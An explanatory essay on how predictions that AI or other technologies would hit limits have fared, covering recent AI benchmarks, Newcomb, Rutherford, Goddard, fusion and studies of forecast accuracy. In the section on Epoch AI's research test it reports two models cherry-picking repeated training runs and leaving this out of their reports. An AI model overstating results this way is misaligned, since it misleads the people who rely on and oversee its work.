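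Games now provide harder tests of planning. *Google's Gemini AI Agents Beat Minecraft After 27 Hours* (Leong, 2026) reports that in October 2026 four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 finished Minecraft in 27 hours, starting from nothing and without human help. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that models which could barely beat that strategy game a few months earlier now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest. Models are weaker still at writing programs that play StarCraft, a fast war game. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model had an hour to write one, and the best model's programs won only 7% of games against three of the strongest programs written by people. An hour is a tight limit, but the prediction that AI would struggle with planning still holds in part.

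**Original mathematics.** In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%. Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, 14 years before that deadline.

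**Long software projects.** In May 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, listed five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, and offered to bet on them. One was to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description. AI can now write programs that long. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude had written a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. But the compiler had bugs, and fixing them often broke something that had worked, so the "bug-free" part of the prediction still held.

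Marcus also predicted that AI would be unable to convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Models now do this for new research within days, so that prediction is close to failing. His prediction that no AI would work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much safer.

### The AAAI survey

The best-known recent doubts about neural networks come from a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) presented the results alongside LeCun's view that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

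According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 67% of them from universities. They could choose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, for example (AAAI, 2025), so the 76% may also be a share of fewer than 475 people. Those who chose to answer may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

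The survey question was about a method. Over 60% of respondents thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working partly with explicit rules and symbols, which computers can do. The panel of researchers behind the survey addressed possibility more directly. In its chapter on robots and other AI with a physical body, it wrote that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to building such agents with human-level performance or better, and that researchers may already have some or even most of the parts. LeCun evidently thinks the goal is achievable too, since he left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that pursues it by another method.

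It is hard to check whether the 76% were right because "scaling up" is ambiguous. Since early 2025, developers have made training runs larger, but they have also extended the reasoning training that began with o1 and added software that preserves a model's memory. If the resulting systems reached AGI, a respondent could fairly say that scaling alone had not been enough.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. Surveys about dates give a different impression but are compatible with the AAAI result, since someone can doubt today's method and still expect researchers to find a better one. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about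 as much as a "technology of the century".

### What critics still call missing

Most critics count the inability to **learn on the job** among the main limits of neural networks. A new employee improves over months, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. Anything it learns at work has to fit into its notes or the text it is currently reading. Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes an experiment in which Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 rounds of three competitive games, and measured how they chose their moves. At first the students tended to choose the largest immediate gain. Within about ten games most had learned to look further ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on the measure for their game. Four types of AI agent designed to learn from experience made only brief and uneven gains. The agents reflected on their games, but this did not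 lastingly change how they played.

Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays of a complicated board game, and that they improved nearly as much as people do. This is good evidence that fixed weights don't prevent learning over a few hours. A job that takes years to master would require a model to retain far more, and ten plays of one game can't show whether notes are enough for that.

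Of Marcus's earlier criticisms, the one about **learning from few examples** has held up best. In 2018 he described deep learning as "data hungry", and it still is. A ten-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Meta trained Behemoth on more than 30 trillion tokens. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* cites Marcus for a stronger argument, that human-level AI would need more data than anyone could generate or acquire, but nobody has established that. Models also need most of their data in training, before they start work. After training, Astra could learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than most people, so the amount of data it needed in training is a poor guide to how many examples it needs afterwards.

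**Reliability** matters more as AI takes on longer jobs. LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes that a model doesn't notice. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of an unnoticed, fatal mistake, the whole job succeeds only 37% of the time. For the job to succeed 90% of the time, the rate per step has to fall to 0.1%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This is rapid progress, since AI had failed every task in an earlier trial by their colleague Anson Ho, but an employer would still have to find what was missing from the work.

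**Physical skill** has changed least. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in 2018 that manipulating objects with a robot arm had been a research goal for decades, and he suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. In March 2025 the AAAI panel wrote that nobody could yet build a robot or similar agent with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. A month later the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training, though it still made many mistakes.

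### Epoch AI's test of research ideas

The remaining complaint is that AI can carry out research but doesn't have original ideas. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results. Epoch looked for a recent human invention the models could not have read about, and chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to running and analysing the experiments.

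On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have got even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the best results, which may have been better only by luck. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final report barely mentioned them, and Sol's report left them out. An employer would therefore have to check all of their research, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

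By the time Epoch AI finished, newer models had come out, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the task mostly tested their execution. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, without citing a source for the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several bad results. Neither fully matched the human method, which suggests that making an idea work is also a bottleneck.

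The comparison is a rather demanding test of the models, because SDPO is a published success, and many human researchers with 3,000 hours of processor time would also have come away with nothing. Epoch AI used only one task and didn't give it to a sample of people. Other evidence points in the same direction, though. Prime Intellect let recent models, including Fable 5 and Sol, run their own AI experiments without internet access, and none came up with a fundamentally new method. The Decoder reported that Anthropic itself judged in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in approach.

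Some of the AI proofs of 2026 contained ideas that experts had missed for decades, which is hard to reconcile with these results if originality is a single ability that a machine either has or lacks. Part of the explanation may be that later, stronger models found some of those proofs. Feedback is probably another reason, because a proof checker can show within minutes whether an argument works, while a training experiment takes hours and gives a noisy result that a model can easily misread or exploit.

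### Whether the next limit will fall too

People who expect AI to succeed often complain that when a machine passes a test, critics decide the test never required intelligence. Kambhampati's new category for o1 looks a little like this, but he had reasons for it. The model's developers had changed its training, and it used far more computation per answer.

Critics reply that the tests were poor measures from the start, and the critics are often right. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had verified one benchmark, found three flawed and could not judge four others for lack of information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues add that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. METR (2026), which estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete, found that its result for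 GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored the runs.

But a poor test can also make AI look worse than it is. Like Astra, Sol did better on ARC-AGI-3 with its memory preserved. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The lower score was partly a result of the test software, so a critic who cited it as a limit of the model would have been partly wrong.

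Replacing a bad test is reasonable, but a critic who predicted that machines would fail the old one was still wrong. Marcus's list is useful because he fixed the tasks and the date in advance, so anyone can count the results in 2029.

Whether past failures of prediction tell us about the next one depends partly on how we choose the cases. People remember LeCun's table because he was so clearly wrong. The AI Impacts list is a fairer sample because AI Impacts finished it in about 2019, before the outcomes were known. It includes six abilities that critics thought the methods of the time could not produce, or not easily: building causal models, combining parts of language, learning abstract rules, handling nested structure, transferring lessons between tasks, and using common sense. Judged by what they can do, today's models have all six to a considerable degree, though researchers still argue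 about causal reasoning. The list also mentions open-ended question answering, which chatbots now do every day. The main limits on the list that remain are the need for large amounts of training data and the difficulty of robot manipulation.

The critics have a poor record here, but their seven failures are not independent, because a few changes, chiefly much larger language models and training in reasoning, probably explain most of them. One run of luck with one family of methods could produce the whole list, and that luck could end. Researchers also overcame several of the limits, including XOR, only by changing the method, so some critics were right about the networks they had tested. Those cases are evidence that researchers can overcome a method's limits, but weaker evidence that the present method needs no further changes.

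Human-level AI also requires every ability on the list at once. Suppose that five are still missing and that each has an 80% chance of arriving by some date. If the chances are independent, there is only a 33% chance that all five will arrive by then. The figure is higher if one breakthrough would supply several of them, and reaches 80% if it would supply all five. So someone can expect each limit to be overcome by that date and still doubt that all of them will be.

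Neural networks gained abilities fastest mostly where developers had plenty of text or an easy way to check answers. Robotics still has neither, and research that depends on slow, noisy experiments has few easy ways to check answers. The record of past predictions is therefore a better guide to the next predicted limit in mathematics than to the next one in household robotics.

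## Technologies declared impossible, and technologies promised that never came

Neural networks are a recent case, but people who warn against betting on an obstacle usually cite older technologies that respected people dismissed, especially aeroplanes, atomic energy and rockets. Many of the famous quotations are repeated with large parts missing, and usually without the sceptics' reasons.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

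On 7 October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. Two weeks later Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known astronomers in America, published an essay on the prospects for flight in *The Independent*, a weekly magazine. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew eight weeks later.

Newcomb's main argument was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area. In the essay, reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), he imagines a machine small enough for a watch-case that can carry a button around a room. Each enlargement makes it less able to support itself, and he doubted that a machine of any size would carry a person.

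The rule is correct, but Newcomb admitted that it applies only to exact enlargements of one design. He also knew that a wing can carry any weight if it moves fast enough. Lift grows with the area of the wing and the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can stay up by flying about 1.4 times as fast. That takes about 11 times the power, and Newcomb thought the doubled engine would supply less than eight times. The builder therefore needs an engine with more power for its weight, which is a practical obstacle.

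Newcomb rejected speed as a way to stay in the air because he couldn't see how a pilot moving at several hundred feet per second would land. But the Wrights gave their machine 510 square feet of wing, so it could fly at about 45 feet per second. Their petrol engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds, while Newcomb had been thinking of steam engines and electric batteries. Glider pilots also already had experience of landing. *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, an article from the American aviation enthusiasts' association EAA, mentions that Otto Lilienthal and Octave Chanute were regularly making controlled glides in the 1890s.

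In his most quoted sentence, from the 1906 reprint, Newcomb called it as certain as any physical fact that nobody could combine "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force" into a practical machine for flying people long distances. He then allowed, in a passage usually left out, that a material a hundred times as strong as steel, together with a new kind of force, might change the answer. In the 1903 version, which Today in Science History quotes, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal forces that let people fly between continents faster than birds. By 1906, after the Wrights had flown, he had weakened this to "not impossible". He wrongly thought that flight had to wait for a great discovery, when spruce, cloth, wire and a petrol engine were enough.

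According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of how Americans received news of the Wrights' flights, many people doubted the reports partly because scientists like Newcomb had argued in print that flight was impossible.

The other famous prediction of 1903 was *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a New York Times editorial published two days after Langley's failure and 69 days before the Wrights flew. It is usually quoted as a forecast that flight would take one to ten million years. The writer supposed that a bird might need 1,000 years to evolve from rudimentary wings to easy flight, or 10,000 if it started with none, and joked that mathematicians and mechanics might match this in a million years or more, provided someone could overcome the relation between weight and strength in materials. The numbers were sarcastic, but the reasoning was serious, and it was bad because the time blind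 evolution takes to produce a wing is no guide to how long an engineer will take.

In another editorial on 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, the Times advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money after his second failure (Futility Closet, *Pie in the Sky*, 2011).

The physicist Lord Kelvin also belongs in this group. People usually attribute the statement "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" to him without a source, but EAA quotes two better-documented remarks. In 1896 he wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning, and in 1902 he told a newspaper that no aeroplane would ever be "practically successful". He cited no law of physics as a reason in either remark.

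### Rutherford, Szilard and "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium atoms by firing protons at them with a new machine. Newspapers promised limitless energy. Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, answered them in a speech at Leicester on 11 September 1933.

Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on which report of his words is accurate. The next day's *Times* of London, quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), had him say that nobody could expect to obtain energy "in this way", and that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power "was talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", and that version was right. In New Zealand, the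 Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) reported simply that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine. "Merest moonshine", often quoted as Rutherford's phrase, comes from a summary in the journal *Nature*. But his biographer Arthur Eve has him adding that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for it to be worth money, which was wrong.

His reasoning was sound for the machine he had in mind. Splitting a lithium atom released about 17 times the energy of a proton accelerated through a million volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split an atom. At that voltage the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released, a gap that refining it was unlikely to close.

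The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, offered a way round this obstacle because it has no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel it. In January 1936 Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if only somebody could produce them using little energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible weapon. Around 1930 Rutherford did tell a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence, but Badash and colleagues find it hard to say whether he meant it seriously.

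Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a newspaper, and it irritated him. While crossing a London street, he imagined an element whose atoms would each absorb one neutron and release two. Those two would split two more atoms and release four neutrons, and so on. After about 80 doublings, this chain reaction would have split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. *Anniversary* (Adams, 2013) dates the idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. Szilard was later unsure even of the month, and the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the timing is disputed.

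Adams also writes that the concept worked the first time anyone tried it, which is true of the general idea but not of the scheme Szilard patented. The main example in the patent, which Szilard first filed in 1934, would not have worked. Wellerstein found that it passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium and depends on a hypothetical particle made of two neutrons. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, and Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable at the time to dismiss him. The discovery he lacked came in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons had turned uranium into much lighter barium. The first controlled chain reaction ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

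The idea may have come only a day after the denial, but a working reactor followed nine years later, after a discovery that almost nobody had foreseen. A person who relied on Rutherford in 1933 would have been safe for five years and then had very little warning.

Other scientists did not all agree with him. Albert Einstein called attempts to release the energy fruitless in 1934, and Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. But the chemists Frederick Soddy and Francis Aston had expected success for years, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. The Russian physicist Lev Landau gave the best answer in 1934, when he said that getting atomic energy with charged particles looked like fiction, but that all anyone needed was a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons.

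### The rocket that had nothing to push against

In January 1920 the Smithsonian published a report by the American physicist Robert Goddard on reaching extreme altitudes, which discussed sending a rocket to the Moon. On 13 January an editorial writer at the New York Times agreed that the rocket was a promising way to reach the top of the atmosphere, but denied that it could work in space. He wrote that to think otherwise was to "deny a fundamental law of dynamics", and that Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

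The law he meant was Newton's third, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, and he had misunderstood it. A rocket throws gas backwards, and the gas pushes the rocket forwards, whether or not there is air behind it. Goddard had already tested this by firing small rockets in a vacuum.

The newspaper corrected itself on 17 July 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon. It said further investigation had confirmed Newton's findings and that a rocket could definitely work in a vacuum, and added, "The Times regrets the error."

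In 1926 the chemist Alexander Bickerton, a more careful critic, made a subtler mistake. He calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. Both figures are about right, but only the payload has to escape, and a rocket leaves nearly all its fuel behind. The Saturn V weighed about 2,900 tonnes at launch and sent about 45 tonnes towards the Moon.

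Both critics appealed to real physics, but even a perfectly secure law is an obstacle only if it forbids the thing in question, and people can be wrong about whether it does. Lucas made the same kind of mistake with Gödel's theorem, which is true but doesn't imply what he needed it to.

### Clarke's law

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned stories like these into a rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). As worded in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the rule is that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" who states that something is possible is "almost certainly right", but one who states that it is impossible is "very probably wrong". EAA cites a slightly milder 1969 version from *The New Yorker*. By "elderly", Clarke meant over thirty in physics, and perhaps over forty in other fields. Rutherford was 62 when he gave his speech, and Newcomb was 68 when he wrote his essay.

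Clarke distinguished two ways critics go wrong. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but won't accept the conclusion they support. Clarke put Newcomb and Bickerton in this group. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts, but the decisive fact hasn't been discovered yet. Clarke put Rutherford, who could not have known about uranium fission, in this second group.

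Readers can catch a failure of nerve at the time by checking the critic's sums and assumptions. An engineer in 1903 could have pointed out that a large aeroplane didn't have to be an exact enlargement of a small one. A failure of imagination can't be detected until somebody makes the missing discovery. Dettmers's case against AGI, for example, may be right about digital chips and still fail because of hardware that nobody has invented yet.

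The first half of Clarke's law is hard to disprove. A scientist who says that something is possible, without giving a date, can never be proved wrong, because however long it fails to appear, it might still appear later. The second half is a joke with some truth in it, but it is false as a general rule, since distinguished scientists have long said, correctly, that perpetual motion is impossible.

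### Barriers that held

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would stop examining designs for perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, double the cube or trisect an angle, because they wasted its time. The Academy has turned out to be right about all four.

In his case against flight, Newcomb suggested that it might belong to the same "great class of problems with which man can never cope" as three geometrical problems that ask for a construction with only a ruler and compasses. The comparison fails because mathematicians proved in the nineteenth century that those constructions are impossible, while Newcomb had only a list of difficulties with flight. People had tried and failed at both for centuries, so nobody could distinguish them by their long records of failure.

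The Academy, though, made its decision in 1775, before the proofs were complete and several decades before physicists formulated the conservation of energy. It relied on experience and a general sense of how machines work. Experts can therefore be right that something is impossible without a physical law to support them. But nobody in 1775 could have been as sure as people can be now, because conservation of energy has since passed every test in chemistry, engineering and particle physics.

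Travel faster than light is the other standard example. According to Einstein's special theory of relativity, the energy of an object of mass *m* moving at speed *v* is

*E* = *mc*² / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. As *v* approaches *c*, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero, so the energy needed grows without limit. Engineers see this every day. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, travel only about three metres per second slower than light, and adding more energy barely speeds them up.

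This barrier has also survived a public challenge. In September 2011 an experiment called OPERA reported that neutrinos sent from CERN to Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second too soon for light. Most physicists refused to believe it, and they looked very much like Clarke's elderly scientists. The next year the team found a badly connected optical cable. (Some solutions of Einstein's later theory of gravity would let a ship outrun light by distorting the space around it, but they appear to need a form of negative energy that nobody knows how to produce in useful amounts.)

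In these cases, unlike flight and atomic power, a specific law forbids the result. The law makes exact predictions that could have failed, and it covers every method. Newcomb's rule about size covered one design at a time, and Rutherford's figures covered one kind of experiment. The arguments against human-level AI look more like Newcomb's and Rutherford's. For instance, Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system well enough is not a law that has survived exact tests.

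### Promises that failed or came late

Optimists have been wrong too. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, but they had to withdraw the claim within months.

As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies homes with electricity. Physics permits fusion but makes it very hard without the sun's gravity. The fuel has to reach more than 100 million degrees in the usual designs, and it keeps escaping from the magnetic fields that hold it. Lack of money also slowed progress. A 1976 US government plan scheduled a demonstration reactor for between 1990 and 2005, depending on the budget, but Congress then provided less than even the slowest schedule required. In December 2022 the National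 Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers put in, and by 2025 it had got out about four times as much as they put in. But the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for a shot that yields 8.6, so the facility as a whole still uses far more energy than it produces, which was Rutherford's objection to Cockcroft and Walton's machine as a source of power.

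**Flying cars** failed for different reasons. Henry Ford reportedly predicted in 1940 that a combination of aeroplane and motor car was coming. Moulton Taylor's Aerocar flew in 1949, and American regulators approved it in 1956, but Taylor built only about half a dozen. It was expensive and mediocre as both a car and an aeroplane, and the owner needed a pilot's licence and a runway. The main causes were cost and lack of demand, though some writers blame regulation and lawsuits for holding back small aircraft in general. Slovakia certified a newer flying car in 2022, and several companies are developing electric air taxis that take off vertically. In 2026 these are still novelties that hardly anyone uses to get to work.

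**Supersonic passenger travel** worked but did not last. In the 1960s American aviation officials expected airlines to need about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990. Congress ended funding for Boeing's design in 1971, and only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service. The main causes were fuel costs and the American ban on supersonic flight over land. In June 2025 the US president ordered officials to lift the ban, a few months after the company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft. Passengers still cannot book a supersonic flight in 2026, and it is as doubtful as it was in 1976 that enough of them would pay for one.

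**Artificial intelligence** has one of the worst records for predictions. Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do "any work that a man can do". People usually cite his 1965 book for this, but *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) dates it to 1960, so the deadline was 1980 or 1985. In 1961, Claude Shannon expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. The most extreme forecast appeared in 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him, but he had earlier predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021).

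Governments and companies funded AI because of this optimism, then withdrew their money. Funding fell sharply after very negative British and American reviews in 1973. It returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which were programs built from specialists' written rules. These failed for roughly the reason Dreyfus had given. The next collapse was so severe that when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

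Simon's and Minsky's predictions failed because the methods were too limited and the computers far too slow, not because of regulation or lack of demand. The fastest computer of 1970 did roughly ten million operations per second. Carlsmith estimates that a hundred million times as many are probably enough to match a brain. Simon and Minsky had no such estimate, but they could have asked for one before they named a date. Their mistake was the optimist's version of a failure of nerve, in which the forecaster ignores a difficulty he could have measured.

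In 2026 Simon's prediction is still false, at least for physical work, four decades or more after its deadline. In 2021 Mitchell also named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. Elon Musk had promised in 2019 that more than a million fully self-driving Teslas would be on the road within a year. Since 2021 chatbots have become common and driverless taxis have begun carrying passengers in several cities, but housekeeping robots are still mostly demonstrations. Mitchell also quoted a 2008 forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Whether he was right depends on how one defines human level.

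All four technologies were physically possible, so their failures aren't evidence that anything is impossible in principle. But they count against the assumption that a possible technology will arrive on time, or that people will want it when it does. Concorde and fusion are therefore better precedents for a bet that AI will stall than perpetual motion is.

### What the lists leave out

Collections of foolish denials include only the denials that turned out to be wrong. Suppose experts dismiss a hundred proposed inventions and are right about 95 of them. Nobody quotes the 95, because correct dismissals aren't funny. The other five go into books of bad predictions, where experts seem to be wrong every time.

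Newcomb's own writings contain some of the forgotten successes. In his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he recalls that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists who called the idea absurd were mocked, but they were right. In the flying-machine essay he also dismissed a plan to lift a balloon by pumping all the air out of a thin shell, because no known material could withstand the pressure outside. Nobody has built a practical one since. He made these judgements in much the same way as his judgement about aeroplanes, but he is known for the one he got wrong.

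Some entries on the lists are also made up. Charles Duell, the American patent commissioner, supposedly said in 1899 that everything that could be invented had been invented. Researchers who looked for the remark found no evidence that he made it. A list of sceptics also leaves out the people who disagreed with them at the time. After Langley's first crash, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome* defended him and regretted the newspapers' scorn.

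Lists of failed promises have the same fault in reverse. They include flying cars but not the dishwasher, because once a promise comes true, it soon stops looking like a prediction. They also depend on when they were written. A list from 2021 could have included conversational machines, and one from 1935 could have included atomic power. Even inventors can promise too little. According to *Another Hope Fading*, a newspaper report from the early years of flight, the Wrights did not expect the flying machine to revolutionise transport, and thought its main value would be in war and in reaching inaccessible places.

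One clear counterexample is enough to refute the rule that experts are always right when they call something impossible, and flight, atomic power and rockets are three. These cases also show how experts make this mistake, usually by taking a limit on one method for a limit on all of them. But they can't show how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, because nobody knows how many similar denials were correct.

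An expert denial is stronger evidence when experts rarely dismiss inventions that work. Suppose they dismiss nine out of ten inventions that will never work and half of those that will. Someone who starts with even odds and then hears a denial should put the chance that the invention is hopeless at about 64%, so the denial is weak evidence. If the experts can derive their denial from a law as well tested as the conservation of energy, they will almost never dismiss something that works, and the same person should be nearly certain that the invention is hopeless.

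Newcomb was wrong about aeroplanes, but he was right about a mistake the optimists made. He complained that they answered every objection with "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", which doesn't follow. Aeroplanes are not evidence that a machine will think, just as the railway and the telephone were not evidence that aeroplanes would fly. The success of aeroplanes is only a reason to ask sceptics which law of nature a thinking machine would break.

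## How often predicted technologies arrived

To learn how often forecasters are right, researchers have to check every prediction on a complete list of old ones, including those since forgotten. They most often use a list from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener. The list named a hundred technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century.

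In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from industry and universities independently rate the predictions on Kahn and Wiener's list. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", a 4 meant wrong, and a 5 meant the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The rule is fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 would fail.

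About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in each of the other eight fields. The forecasts the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They gave the lowest ratings to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright attributes the accuracy of the computing forecasts to a steady underlying trend. As computing became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with it, and their work kept the trend going.

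Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to come true. If so, they were more overconfident than untrained people answering quiz questions, who are right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, including "true" artificial intelligence and practical fusion power. They would have bet on these at odds ranging from five to one against to five to one in favor.

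A miss on this list doesn't mean the technology was impossible, because technologies that hadn't arrived yet also counted as misses. The 45% is the share that arrived within 33 years, so the share that eventually arrives must be at least as high.

### Other reviews, and how much depends on the marking

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, got a better result. They checked forecasts several writers made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, and found an average accuracy of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Forecasts about information systems were again more accurate than forecasts about physical ones.

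*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference. Wrong dates were as likely to be too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, and the data did not show why. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, written for the US Defense Department, found that extending measured trends gave better dates than asking for opinions.

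The military forecasters' 0.76 doesn't show that they were better than Kahn and Wiener, at 45%, because they may have predicted easier things. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, points out that reviews of this kind rarely include a baseline, such as what an ordinary educated person would have guessed at the time. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and many were vague. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check (it was about 370), but a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is not, because it's unclear whether a chess computer should count. Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up study of at least 400 long-range forecasts and found that study hard to learn from too.

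In 2022 the research consultancy Arb scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders. Excluding ambiguous cases, Clarke was right about 47% of the time, Asimov 44% and Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's poor, and concluded that futurists' record overall was "fine". He was arguing against the view that looking decades ahead is hopeless, and for that purpose being right nearly half the time on difficult questions is a good result.

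Later that year, the programmer Dan Luu objected that Arb's marking was too generous to vague predictions. When he marked well-known futurists himself, he put Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", below 10%. Kurzweil had marked his own predictions for 2009 and judged 78% entirely correct. Their lists were not identical, but a gap that large must be partly due to the marking. Luu also found that people who knew a subject in detail did far better than those who assumed that exponential progress would solve everything.

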